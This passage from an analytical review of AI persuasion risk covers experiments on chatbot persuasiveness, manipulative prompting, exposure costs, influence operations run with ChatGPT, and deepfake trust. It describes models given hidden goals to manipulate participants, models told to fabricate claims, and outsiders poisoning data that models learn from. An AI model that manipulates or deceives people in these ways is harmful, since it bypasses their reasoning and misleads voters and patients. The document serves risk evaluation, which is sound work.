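Giving the model information about the participant, a common worry in debates about political advertising, added 0.4 points. The instructions in the prompt made a larger difference. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Prompts for moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a method that relies on listening and shared experience) did worse than the basic instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all their conditions.

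The claims also became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Under the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. However, false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large open model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. A test that records only the change in opinion could give two models the same score even if one left its audience much worse informed.

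The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who disagreed at the start, the estimate was 26.1 points. Persuasive capability clearly matters once people are listening, but much of it comes from choices that a user can make after a model's release. A low score from a test of one model with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe in the hands of somebody who can rewrite the prompt or add a reward model.

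### Voters, campaign advertisements and expert persuaders

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion in three elections, in the US, Canada and Poland. The models changed voters' minds by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Lin's group used 12 models and examined 27 persuasive strategies. In one variation, they forbade the models to use facts to see how much of the effect depended on facts.

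*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) points out that such a ban may make a model generally worse at conversation. It also notes that Lin's group compared its models with political advertisements only indirectly, using earlier studies with different participants.

Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison in two experiments with 19,145 participants. They tested seven models from four companies on two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower in-state college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. They recorded whether each participant supported the position afterwards, so their effects are changes in the percentage of people who support it and aren't comparable with points on a 0–100 scale. On tuition, conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign-style video of 30 to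 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, AI raised support by 13.6 points and a video by 5.9. The 5.9 figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study, because the video failed to display in this one. Participants who talked with an AI also spent longer on the subject, with a median of seven turns, so the comparison doesn't show that AI persuades more per minute.

In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. The typical spread among these four newer models is a factor of about 1.2, compared with the 1.5 assumed in the product model's illustrative case. Using 1.2 instead lowers the correlation between effect per person and harm from 0.16 to 0.07.

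Changing the prompt could reverse which model was more persuasive. Chen and colleagues reused the information prompt from the *Science* experiments. Compared with a plain prompt, it raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0, although the margins of error are wide. In 4,790 conversations, they also found no link between citing sources or numbers and a larger change of opinion. Calls to action, such as urging the participant to contact a representative, had the strongest link. These are only correlations, but they leave it unsettled whether facts are what makes AI persuasive in general.

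Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Results varied widely across studies, and many of the models were early ones such as GPT-3.

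*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) used newer models and much better human opponents. It matched 6,923 people with either an AI or a human persuader for a typed conversation, without telling them which. Three of the four experiments measured opinions on UK policies. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and the debaters chose the policies that all the human persuaders would argue about.

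| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

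Everyone except the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments, and no estimate exceeded the average for AI.

The AI's lead depended on speed and length. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage therefore requires people who are willing to read long replies, and half of these conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The result is weak evidence about robocalls or short posts, where the sender gets a few seconds.

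The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers questioned the participants again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A measurement taken right after the conversation is relevant to a vote held the next day, but it overstates several times over how much a single conversation lastingly changes what a public believes. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

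### Ratings of persuasiveness

Showing people a message and asking how convincing they find it is faster and cheaper than running an experiment with a control group. *I understand your perspective* (2026) observes that much of the literature on the persuasiveness of language models is about how persuasive people perceive them to be. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overstate how well a message persuades, because people give answers that sound agreeable or imagine a reaction they would not have.

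The main evidence in favour of ratings comes from research on public campaigns. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude, after correction for measurement error. This correlation is moderate, but it may not show a tester which message is more persuasive. Suppose that readers give message A an average rating of 7 out of 10 and it moves them by 2 points, while message B gets a 5 and moves them by 6. Within each group, the readers who rated the message highest may also have moved furthest, which would produce a positive correlation across people, yet a tester who chose the message with the higher average rating would pick the weaker one. Researchers have to compare averages across messages or models to find out whether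 ratings identify the more persuasive one.

Some recent experiments suggest that people's ratings of how informative an AI is can be a good guide to how much it changes their opinions, but that ratings of its warmth or humanness are a poor guide to persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, participants found it more human (by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale), yet it persuaded them less. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned also fell, by about 12 points. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that, in experiments on conversations about charity, changing the agent's style altered trust and empathy but did not consistently alter donations.

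People are much worse at reporting whether a model has misled them. In the same contest with human persuaders, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. A developer would therefore learn very little about deception by asking users about it.

These failures discredit one outcome measure, not capability tests in general. A tester can replace that measure by recording opinions before and after the conversation and comparing them with a control group's, as the large experiments did.

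### Opinions and actions

A change in opinion is itself a proxy when the feared harm is an action, such as not voting or sending money to a fraudster. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They recruited 14,779 UK adults and had AI models ask them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and clicked the button to sign.

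The conversations raised the rate of petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and by 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus, on average, to the organisation behind the petition. So the effects of AI extend beyond questionnaire answers, at least to actions that take a minute and cost little.

The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the first study's 15 conditions, which combined five models with three kinds of prompt, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across the second study's eight persuasive strategies, it was 0.18.

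Fifteen and eight are very small samples for a correlation. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong positive relation. The strategies in the second study also differed little in their effect on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance could move each estimate by a point or two, which makes any true relation harder to detect. "No evidence of a correlation" describes these results fairly, but "uncorrelated", which the paper uses in a heading, is too strong.

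Other patterns in the data make it more plausible that persuasion affects opinions and actions differently. Across the same conditions, how much participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on opinion (0.87 and 0.85) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the second study, a prompt to give facts about the issue was among the best of the eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Getting supporters to act differs from converting opponents because it doesn't require changing their beliefs.

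This matters for the harm chain, where belief comes before action. A message that stops a campaign's supporters from voting, or sends already angry people into the street, might appear harmless in an experiment that measures opinions.

Opinion tests can still indicate which persuaders will be better at changing behaviour. In the fourth experiment of the contest with human persuaders, an AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI was also better than the human persuaders at changing opinions, although it used a different prompt to raise money. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

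Testers who care about actions should measure actions, and these experiments show that they can do so ethically for petitions and small donations. They can't ethically run such experiments on voter suppression or fraud, so they have to infer the effect on a serious act from the effect on a trivial one.

### Manipulative techniques and their results

A developer can also measure a model's propensity to manipulate people instead of how people react (its efficacy). Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, measured both for Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

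Each participant discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In the policy task the model argued for or against a measure, and participants could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus. In the finance task they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health task they chose between two invented supplements. The researchers compared three conditions:

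- Under explicit steering, the prompt gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques.
- Under non-explicit steering, the prompt gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive the participant or invent information.
- In the control condition, participants turned over cards with one-sided information and met no AI.

Another model then judged whether the policy conversations contained any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% without it. The researchers did not count cues in the finance and health conversations, because they had validated the judging model only for policy.

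Explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative replies, but not clearly better results. In the policy task, both AI conditions beat the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing beliefs and collecting signatures, but the two did not differ significantly. Explicit steering did better in a few comparisons in the other tasks, such as strengthening beliefs about investments and reversing beliefs about supplements.

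A lack of significance doesn't show that the techniques are useless. There were about 1,100 people per condition in each domain, and fewer for each measure of belief, so the study could have missed a difference of several points. Even under explicit steering, about 70% of replies contained no cue. Attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people distrust their surroundings correlated with more change in the model's direction. Appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less, possibly because the model used them when a participant was already resisting. These correlations are exploratory and were not corrected for the number tested.

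A model's propensity to manipulate is worth measuring for its own sake because, as Akbulut and colleagues argue, manipulation wrongs a person by bypassing their reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Measuring propensity also helps a developer predict how a model will treat its users. But Google DeepMind's threshold refers to changes in belief and behaviour, and testers cannot tell from a count of manipulative cues whether a model has reached it. Here too, they can solve the problem by measuring those changes directly.

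### Why one score does not cover many settings

Better outcome measures do not help when the effect changes from one setting to another. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was most effective at changing minds about investments, less so about policy and least about health. Without explicit steering, it was even less likely than the cards to strengthen people's beliefs about a supplement. A developer who had tested only finance or only health would have misjudged the other, either greatly overestimating the model's influence over health or missing the danger in finance.

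Part of this difference may come from the experiment. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive, so the AI looked weaker by comparison. The model's safeguards on medical subjects may also have made it duller, since participants in the health task rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Either way, the score depends on the task and the comparison group as well as the model.

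Results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference in how often people changed their beliefs or acted, whereas most comparisons between the UK and the US did not. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, although their beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons cover how often people changed, not how much more effective the AI was than the cards in each country. The differences are still a serious problem for a company that tests in the UK and releases its model worldwide.

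The results of automated tests also depend on the task. In these tests, a model usually tries to persuade another model, or a model judges the text. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models. In one, the model plays a con artist who asks for donations. In others, it argues for eating less meat, rewrites a text to make it more convincing or defends a wrong answer in a debate. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation between the eight tests that gave reliable results was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

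Some of the disagreement comes from refusals, which counted as zero. The more capable models often declined the manipulative tasks. The tests agreed better when refusals were excluded, but still not well. A low score can therefore mean that a model persuades badly or that it refuses to try, and a model that refuses might still persuade well for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Dementaviciute and colleagues also found that scores on most tests of honest argument tracked general capability, while scores on two of the three reliable tests of manipulation did not. Most of the tests used a model in place of a human audience, so these results show that the tests disagree, but not how people would react.

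This dependence on setting weakens capability tests in general, because giving a model a single score assumes that it is equally persuasive in every setting. A test may still rank persuaders correctly for similar conversations in the same country, even if the size of the effect changes. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead held on all ten policies and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, such as age or political groups. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the models ranked in much the same order on both issues when they averaged over the two prompts.

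Estimating harm requires knowing the size of the effect, which can vary more between audiences than between models. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the models argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 26.2 points when it argued for a higher minimum wage or cheaper tuition, and 11.8 points when it argued against them. The other three models showed similar gaps, with one effect 1.8 to 2.2 times the other. The most persuasive of the four models had only 1.6 times the effect of the least persuasive. The two sets of participants started with different views, so the gap may reflect the listeners, the arguments or both. A forecaster would have learned more about the effect per person from knowing the audience and the side the model argued than from knowing which company built the model.

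## Exposure: how many people meet the content, and at what cost

Exposure covers whether people encounter a piece of content, how often and through which channel. In the product model, it multiplies the effect per person. Participants in persuasion experiments attend to a message because researchers pay them to, but a propagandist has to find an audience first, and most people who could see a message will ignore it.

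### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. People must receive a message, which means encountering it and taking it in, before they can accept or reject it. Experiments that force exposure ensure reception, so they measure little besides acceptance.

The number of people a message persuades is the number who see it multiplied by the share it convinces, so whichever varies more has more influence on the result. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that high-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Suppose 1,000 people see a post and it convinces one in 100, or 10 people. A post three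 times as persuasive would convince 30 people with the same audience, while a post no more persuasive than the first would convince 1,000 if it reached 100,000 people.

The small differences in persuasiveness among frontier models fit this claim.

Content that reaches more people can also be less persuasive. Tucker (2012), in *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, estimated that online adverts with a million more views were on average 10% less persuasive. The larger audience more than made up for this until an advert had 3 to 4 million views, after which the loss of persuasiveness outweighed the extra reach. Commercial adverts from before 2012 are weak evidence about AI propaganda, but the result still limits the essay's argument, because the most widely seen content may not persuade the most people. It is also an example of the negative correlation that would make a persuasion score a worse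 predictor of harm.

A count of people reached does not show how often each person saw the content. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of a single short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also concluded that detecting whether the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media add up would require an unrealistic number of participants. Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether showing ten messages to one person has more or less effect than showing one message to ten people.

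### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of both of Zaller's steps. They began with two survey experiments involving 10,417 participants, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos made by people. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for lower in-state college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 points remained five weeks later.

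The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta adverts and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one statement. Each conversation cost $3.63 in adverts and about 5 cents to run the model, or about $3.68 in total. If these conversations had the same lasting effect as those in the survey, 100 of them would produce five new supporters, at a cost of about $74 each.

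For comparison, the researchers priced video adverts that YouTube viewers cannot skip. Campaign practitioners put the cost at $50 per 1,000 views. The researchers assumed that an advert would keep only 1% of its effect when viewers were not paid to concentrate. An effect of 5 percentage points would then shrink to 0.05 points, or one new supporter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
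|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert, no reward | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta advert offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube video advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who newly supports a policy when surveyed. Chen and colleagues treat each one as a vote, but a person can change their mind about tuition fees without changing how they vote.

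The cheap ways of recruiting people supply only a limited number of them. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advert that offered $1, and 73 of them, fewer than one in 100, held a conversation in which they made at least two statements. If that rate held for 130 million American adults, about half the adult population, the campaign would get 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. A more persuasive model would win more supporters per conversation, but it could do little to affect the 99% who never had one.

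The finding that chatbots cost less per voter than video adverts depends on discounting the survey effect of the videos but not that of the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of its survey effect a video advert would keep in the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the 1% figure, and they acknowledge both this choice and the lack of a chatbot discount as limitations.

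If the same formula uses the experts' median, a 5-point effect shrinks to 0.7 points, and the cost of a persuaded voter falls from $100 to about $7, roughly a tenth of the chatbot's $74. The $7 figure does not appear in the paper. With the formula's other assumptions unchanged, video is cheaper than a $74 chatbot if it keeps more than about 1.4% of its survey effect. The result also depends on the price of views. Google's own figures put that price at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000, which would bring the cost of a persuaded voter to roughly $5 to $16 even with the 1% assumption.

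The chatbot's $74 is probably too low as well. The estimate counts anybody on Meta who wrote one reply, whereas survey participants typically wrote four. When the researchers compared transcripts, they also found the survey participants more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people from Meta. If the chatbot kept 14% of its survey effect, it would cost more than $500 per voter. No one has measured how much smaller the chatbot's effect is on Meta than in the survey, but 14% may be too low, since a person who answers an advert and types a reply is showing more interest than a person waiting for a video to finish.

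Better models have since changed the cost estimates, but by less than these assumptions do. In the same group's 2026 experiments, a conversation about tuition had 1.5 times the immediate effect of a campaign-style video. If that advantage also applied to the lasting effect, the chatbot's cost would fall from $74 to about $49. Choosing between 1% and 14% changes the estimated cost of video by a factor of 14, and that choice depends on how much attention people pay, which no test of a model measures.

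### Vaccine stories on Facebook

The best evidence that exposure can outweigh persuasiveness comes from human-made content. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) examined the common belief that false posts on social media kept Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. It combined laboratory experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links.

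Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive than misleading stories without a flag, but far fewer people saw them, according to MIT Sloan (2024). Many of the unflagged stories came from mainstream news organisations. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a false post about tracking microchips in vaccines with an accurate article about a young, healthy person who died after being vaccinated, which can leave readers with an exaggerated idea of the danger. In total, unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times as much impact as the flagged falsehoods.

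If a flagged post was four times as persuasive per viewer as an unflagged one, the unflagged content would have needed 184 times as many views to do 46 times the damage.

An exploratory analysis in the study suggests that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content. That estimate is less certain than the ratio because it applies effects measured in a laboratory to people scrolling through a feed, who pay less attention. If inattention weakens the effects of both kinds of content by the same proportion, the ratio would stay the same but the 3 million estimate would be too high.

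The ratio has a different weakness. Facebook's fact-checking programme probably helped keep the audience for flagged posts small, so the ratio does not show how many people would have seen the same falsehoods without the flags.

AI evaluations can miss harm because the most damaging content may be true. In a typical safety test, evaluators prompt a model to write false claims about vaccines and record whether it complies. The same model might reasonably summarise an accurate report of a rare death, which would be scored as harmless. The damage depends on how many people see the summary and what they conclude from it about the risk.

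### Whether more misinformation finds more readers

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits how much misinformation people read, even if, as is often feared, AI increases the supply by making false content easier to produce. False stories were already free and abundant before generative AI, and most of them went unnoticed. The average internet user reads very little misinformation, while a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, reads most of it. Conspiracy theories are about equally available online across the world, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries. Since AI doesn't give people more time to read or much more appetite for falsehoods, most of the extra supply should go unread.

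This is persuasive for content that people have to look for, but less so for content that arrives uninvited, such as the forged Biden call, which reached people who had no interest in hearing it. The Facebook study also complicates the idea of demand, because readers of mainstream news may have little desire to read fake stories and still come across misleading ones in the outlets they choose.

Simon and colleagues also doubt that better fakes will make much difference. Photoshop has long let people make convincing false images, and some producers may prefer a rough look because it seems authentic. Reliable news organisations can also use AI to improve their work. Simon and colleagues argue that because people see much more reliable content than misleading content, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to offset this difference.

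Harm can rise a good deal while the overall balance between misinformation and other content barely changes. If 1% of what people read is misinformation and its audience doubles, the share rises to only about 2%, but people are reading twice as much misinformation as before. The overall balance may be the right measure for a government that worries about public knowledge in general, but the doubling matters more to a doctor whose patients refuse a vaccine.

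Simon and colleagues distinguish writing a personalised message from delivering it. A language model can adapt a false story to a reader's beliefs, but advertising systems do the targeting, and the main expense is still reaching people. The researchers also say that the models of 2023 had little direct information about individual users. That claim is now out of date, but the tiny gain from personal information in the large *Science* experiment supports their conclusion. Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and they acknowledge that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

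Nyhan, Pan and colleagues reach a similar position three years later in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026). They expect AI to reinforce existing patterns of exposure, in which most people follow little political news, and they expect public opinion to remain hard to change durably at scale. They see two larger effects: AI makes monitoring and content production easier for groups that lacked the staff or skill, and states that control AI development may build their preferred narratives into the models.

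Both points limit the case against capability scores. Uplift studies measure the gain for weaker groups, which could matter a lot to a group that already has an audience and lacks only writers. And a government that controls a popular chatbot already has readers.

### Chatbots that already have an audience

Simon and colleagues considered chatbots that build relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside in a footnote as speculative. Since then, ordinary use of chatbots has grown enough to weaken the argument about distribution. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of generative AI and elections, notes concern about the growing use of chatbots for searches, news and personal assistance. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users across six chatbot services in March 2025.

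These people start the conversations themselves. If one in 1,000 of them asks about a political controversy on a given day, that makes 121,000 conversations. Obtaining that many through Meta adverts at $3.68 each would cost about $445,000, but whoever controls the model's answers gets them for free. Because the product already has an audience, the model's persuasiveness would predict the possible harm much better in this case.

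Only a few parties are in that position, chiefly the developer and any government able to direct it. An outsider can influence the answers only indirectly, by planting material that a model will learn from or retrieve. The researcher Osmanović Thunström told SEE Check, a fact-checking network, that this "isn't hard", because a claim repeated often enough in the data becomes a fact. The outsider's reach depends on which sources a model uses and how often people ask about the subject, and a test of how well the model argues would measure neither.

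Political campaigns have begun to use their own chatbots. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that voters may receive false information or promises that a campaign does not endorse. A campaign still has to get people to reply, and the Meta trial suggests that strangers rarely do. Its own supporters are probably easier to reach, so campaign chatbots may do more to mobilise supporters than to get opponents to act, as the models did in the petition experiments.

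### The reach of influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shift what a public believes or does. Since 2024, OpenAI has published accounts of the operations it finds on its service. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* reports that the first five, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, neither reached many people nor drew much engagement. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped the operators produce more content and translate it, but did not help them distribute it, which was their main difficulty. That August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reported no sign that another campaign had found a meaningful audience.

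Language models improved greatly over the next two years, but operations that relied on social media comments did not obviously reach more people. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* says in its headline that the operation "achieved basically nothing".

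Researchers worry in particular about networks of AI personas, which could make a fringe opinion look popular by repeating it through many apparently unrelated accounts. The method is already in use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an operator linked to Rybar, a Russian social media brand, who generated batches of comments. Accounts that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world then posted them on X and Telegram.

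In one operation described in the same report, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The same operator produced all of the posts with the same model, so the model's capability cannot explain the difference, but wording, timing and the accounts that carried each post might.

Operators have done better when they use an audience that someone else has already built. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign built around seven invented journalists. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the US and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia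 influence ops busted* (2026). The UK-based Middle East Monitor alone ran at least 21, under four of the invented names, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), which cites NBC News.

The campaign also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement. OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on a "breakout scale" of how far they spread. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. The same people used the same AI service for both, on much the same subject, so the difference in spread is most likely due to the channel. Across the 30 operations it has exposed, OpenAI also found that operations that got content into real media tended to spread further than those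 that relied on fake accounts.

Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* counted 94 stories on an automated American news site, about as many as the Iranian operation placed, but X users had shared the site's articles only four times in total. Shares on one platform are a rough measure of readership, but the site had almost no public profile and had to build an audience from scratch.

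Even so, AI seems to have helped the Iranian campaign reach people. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the technology helped the operators produce language that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks a similar Iranian operation would have struggled more with this a few years ago. Here greater capability increased exposure, contrary to the premise that the two are unrelated.

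However, the increase probably levels off. An editor needs an article to be good enough to publish, and a model that writes better than that does not reach more outlets. Volume was not the obstacle either, since a few fluent writers could produce 100 articles in 15 months, which is fewer than seven a month. Some placements also involved no editor. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication.

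Money can also buy access to an audience. An operator, probably Chinese, used ChatGPT to translate and expand articles that then appeared on news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador, often on the same day. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* says some of the publications may have resulted from a financial arrangement.

The operation that OpenAI rated highest, at Category 5, used AI least for content. The Russian group behind it, which OpenAI exposed in the same October report, mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to its superiors. According to those reports, the group sent Peruvian schools an email in the name of Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place,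 a Polish news site picked up the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

A person could easily forge an email to a school without AI. This one spread because it touched on an old grievance between Poles and Ukrainians, and because journalists and a politician passed it on.

These ratings are limited evidence because they record where a story appeared and who reacted, but not how many people read it or changed their beliefs. OpenAI also sees only the operations that use its models and that it catches, which may be the clumsier ones. And operators exaggerate to their superiors. Bot Mutiny notes that the Russian group took credit for events it had nothing to do with.

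## Trust: how belief depends on the source and on suspicion of fakes

Someone deciding whether to believe a clip may look for signs of forgery, but they also consider who is sharing it, whether it fits what they already think, and how common they suppose fakes to be. A test of how realistic a model's output looks helps predict only whether they will find signs of forgery.

### Vigilance and gullibility

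There is good evidence that people pay attention to sources. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people judged news more truthful when it came from a reputable source than from a fictional or disreputable one. Telling people that a source has a conflict of interest or a record of spreading falsehoods can also weaken the effect of its claims.

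Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, found the same habit among social media users in Sudan's civil war. In March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted an AI-forged recording in which the head of Sudan's army seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Of 106 popular comments on the post, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. Only 10.3% of the reasons for distrust concerned AI, while 37% concerned Gould's reputation or motives. Another 16.4% came from people who accepted the recording as real but rejected Gould's account of what it meant.

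Most of these sceptics were right to doubt the post, but their reasons had little to do with the recording, and they might have rejected a genuine recording from the same person. Some of the distrust was prejudice, as in a comment about Gould's "Jewish media friends". The most popular comments on X are also a poor sample of Sudanese opinion.

Existing opinions affect belief too. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), Republicans found the statements in deepfake videos of Joe Biden more believable than Democrats or independents did.

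There is also good evidence of gullibility. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) summarises truth-default theory, which holds that people accept what they hear as true unless something makes them suspicious. In an experiment reported in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, some participants watched one deepfake and four genuine videos without being told that any might be fake. They were no more likely to notice something out of the ordinary than people who saw only genuine videos.

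These findings are compatible if people judge sources much better than they inspect recordings. A forger can then succeed by using a trusted name, as with the false caller number on the Biden robocalls. People can also misread cues about a speaker. Spearing and colleagues showed British participants a deepfake witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run. The researchers expected an Indian accent to make the witness less credible than a British accent would, because earlier studies had found a bias against foreign accents. But participants believed the Indian-accented version more, possibly because flaws in synthetic speech are easier to hear in a familiar accent.

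### The chance that a convincing clip is real

A short calculation shows how the quality of fakes and their number affect trust. Let p be the share of fakes among the clips a viewer meets, g the chance that a genuine clip passes the viewer's inspection, and q the chance that a fake does. Genuine clips make up 1 − p of the total, so those that pass make up g(1 − p). Fakes that pass make up qp. The probability that a clip is real, given that it looks real, is the genuine share of everything that passes:

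P(real | looks real) = g(1 − p) ÷ (g(1 − p) + qp)

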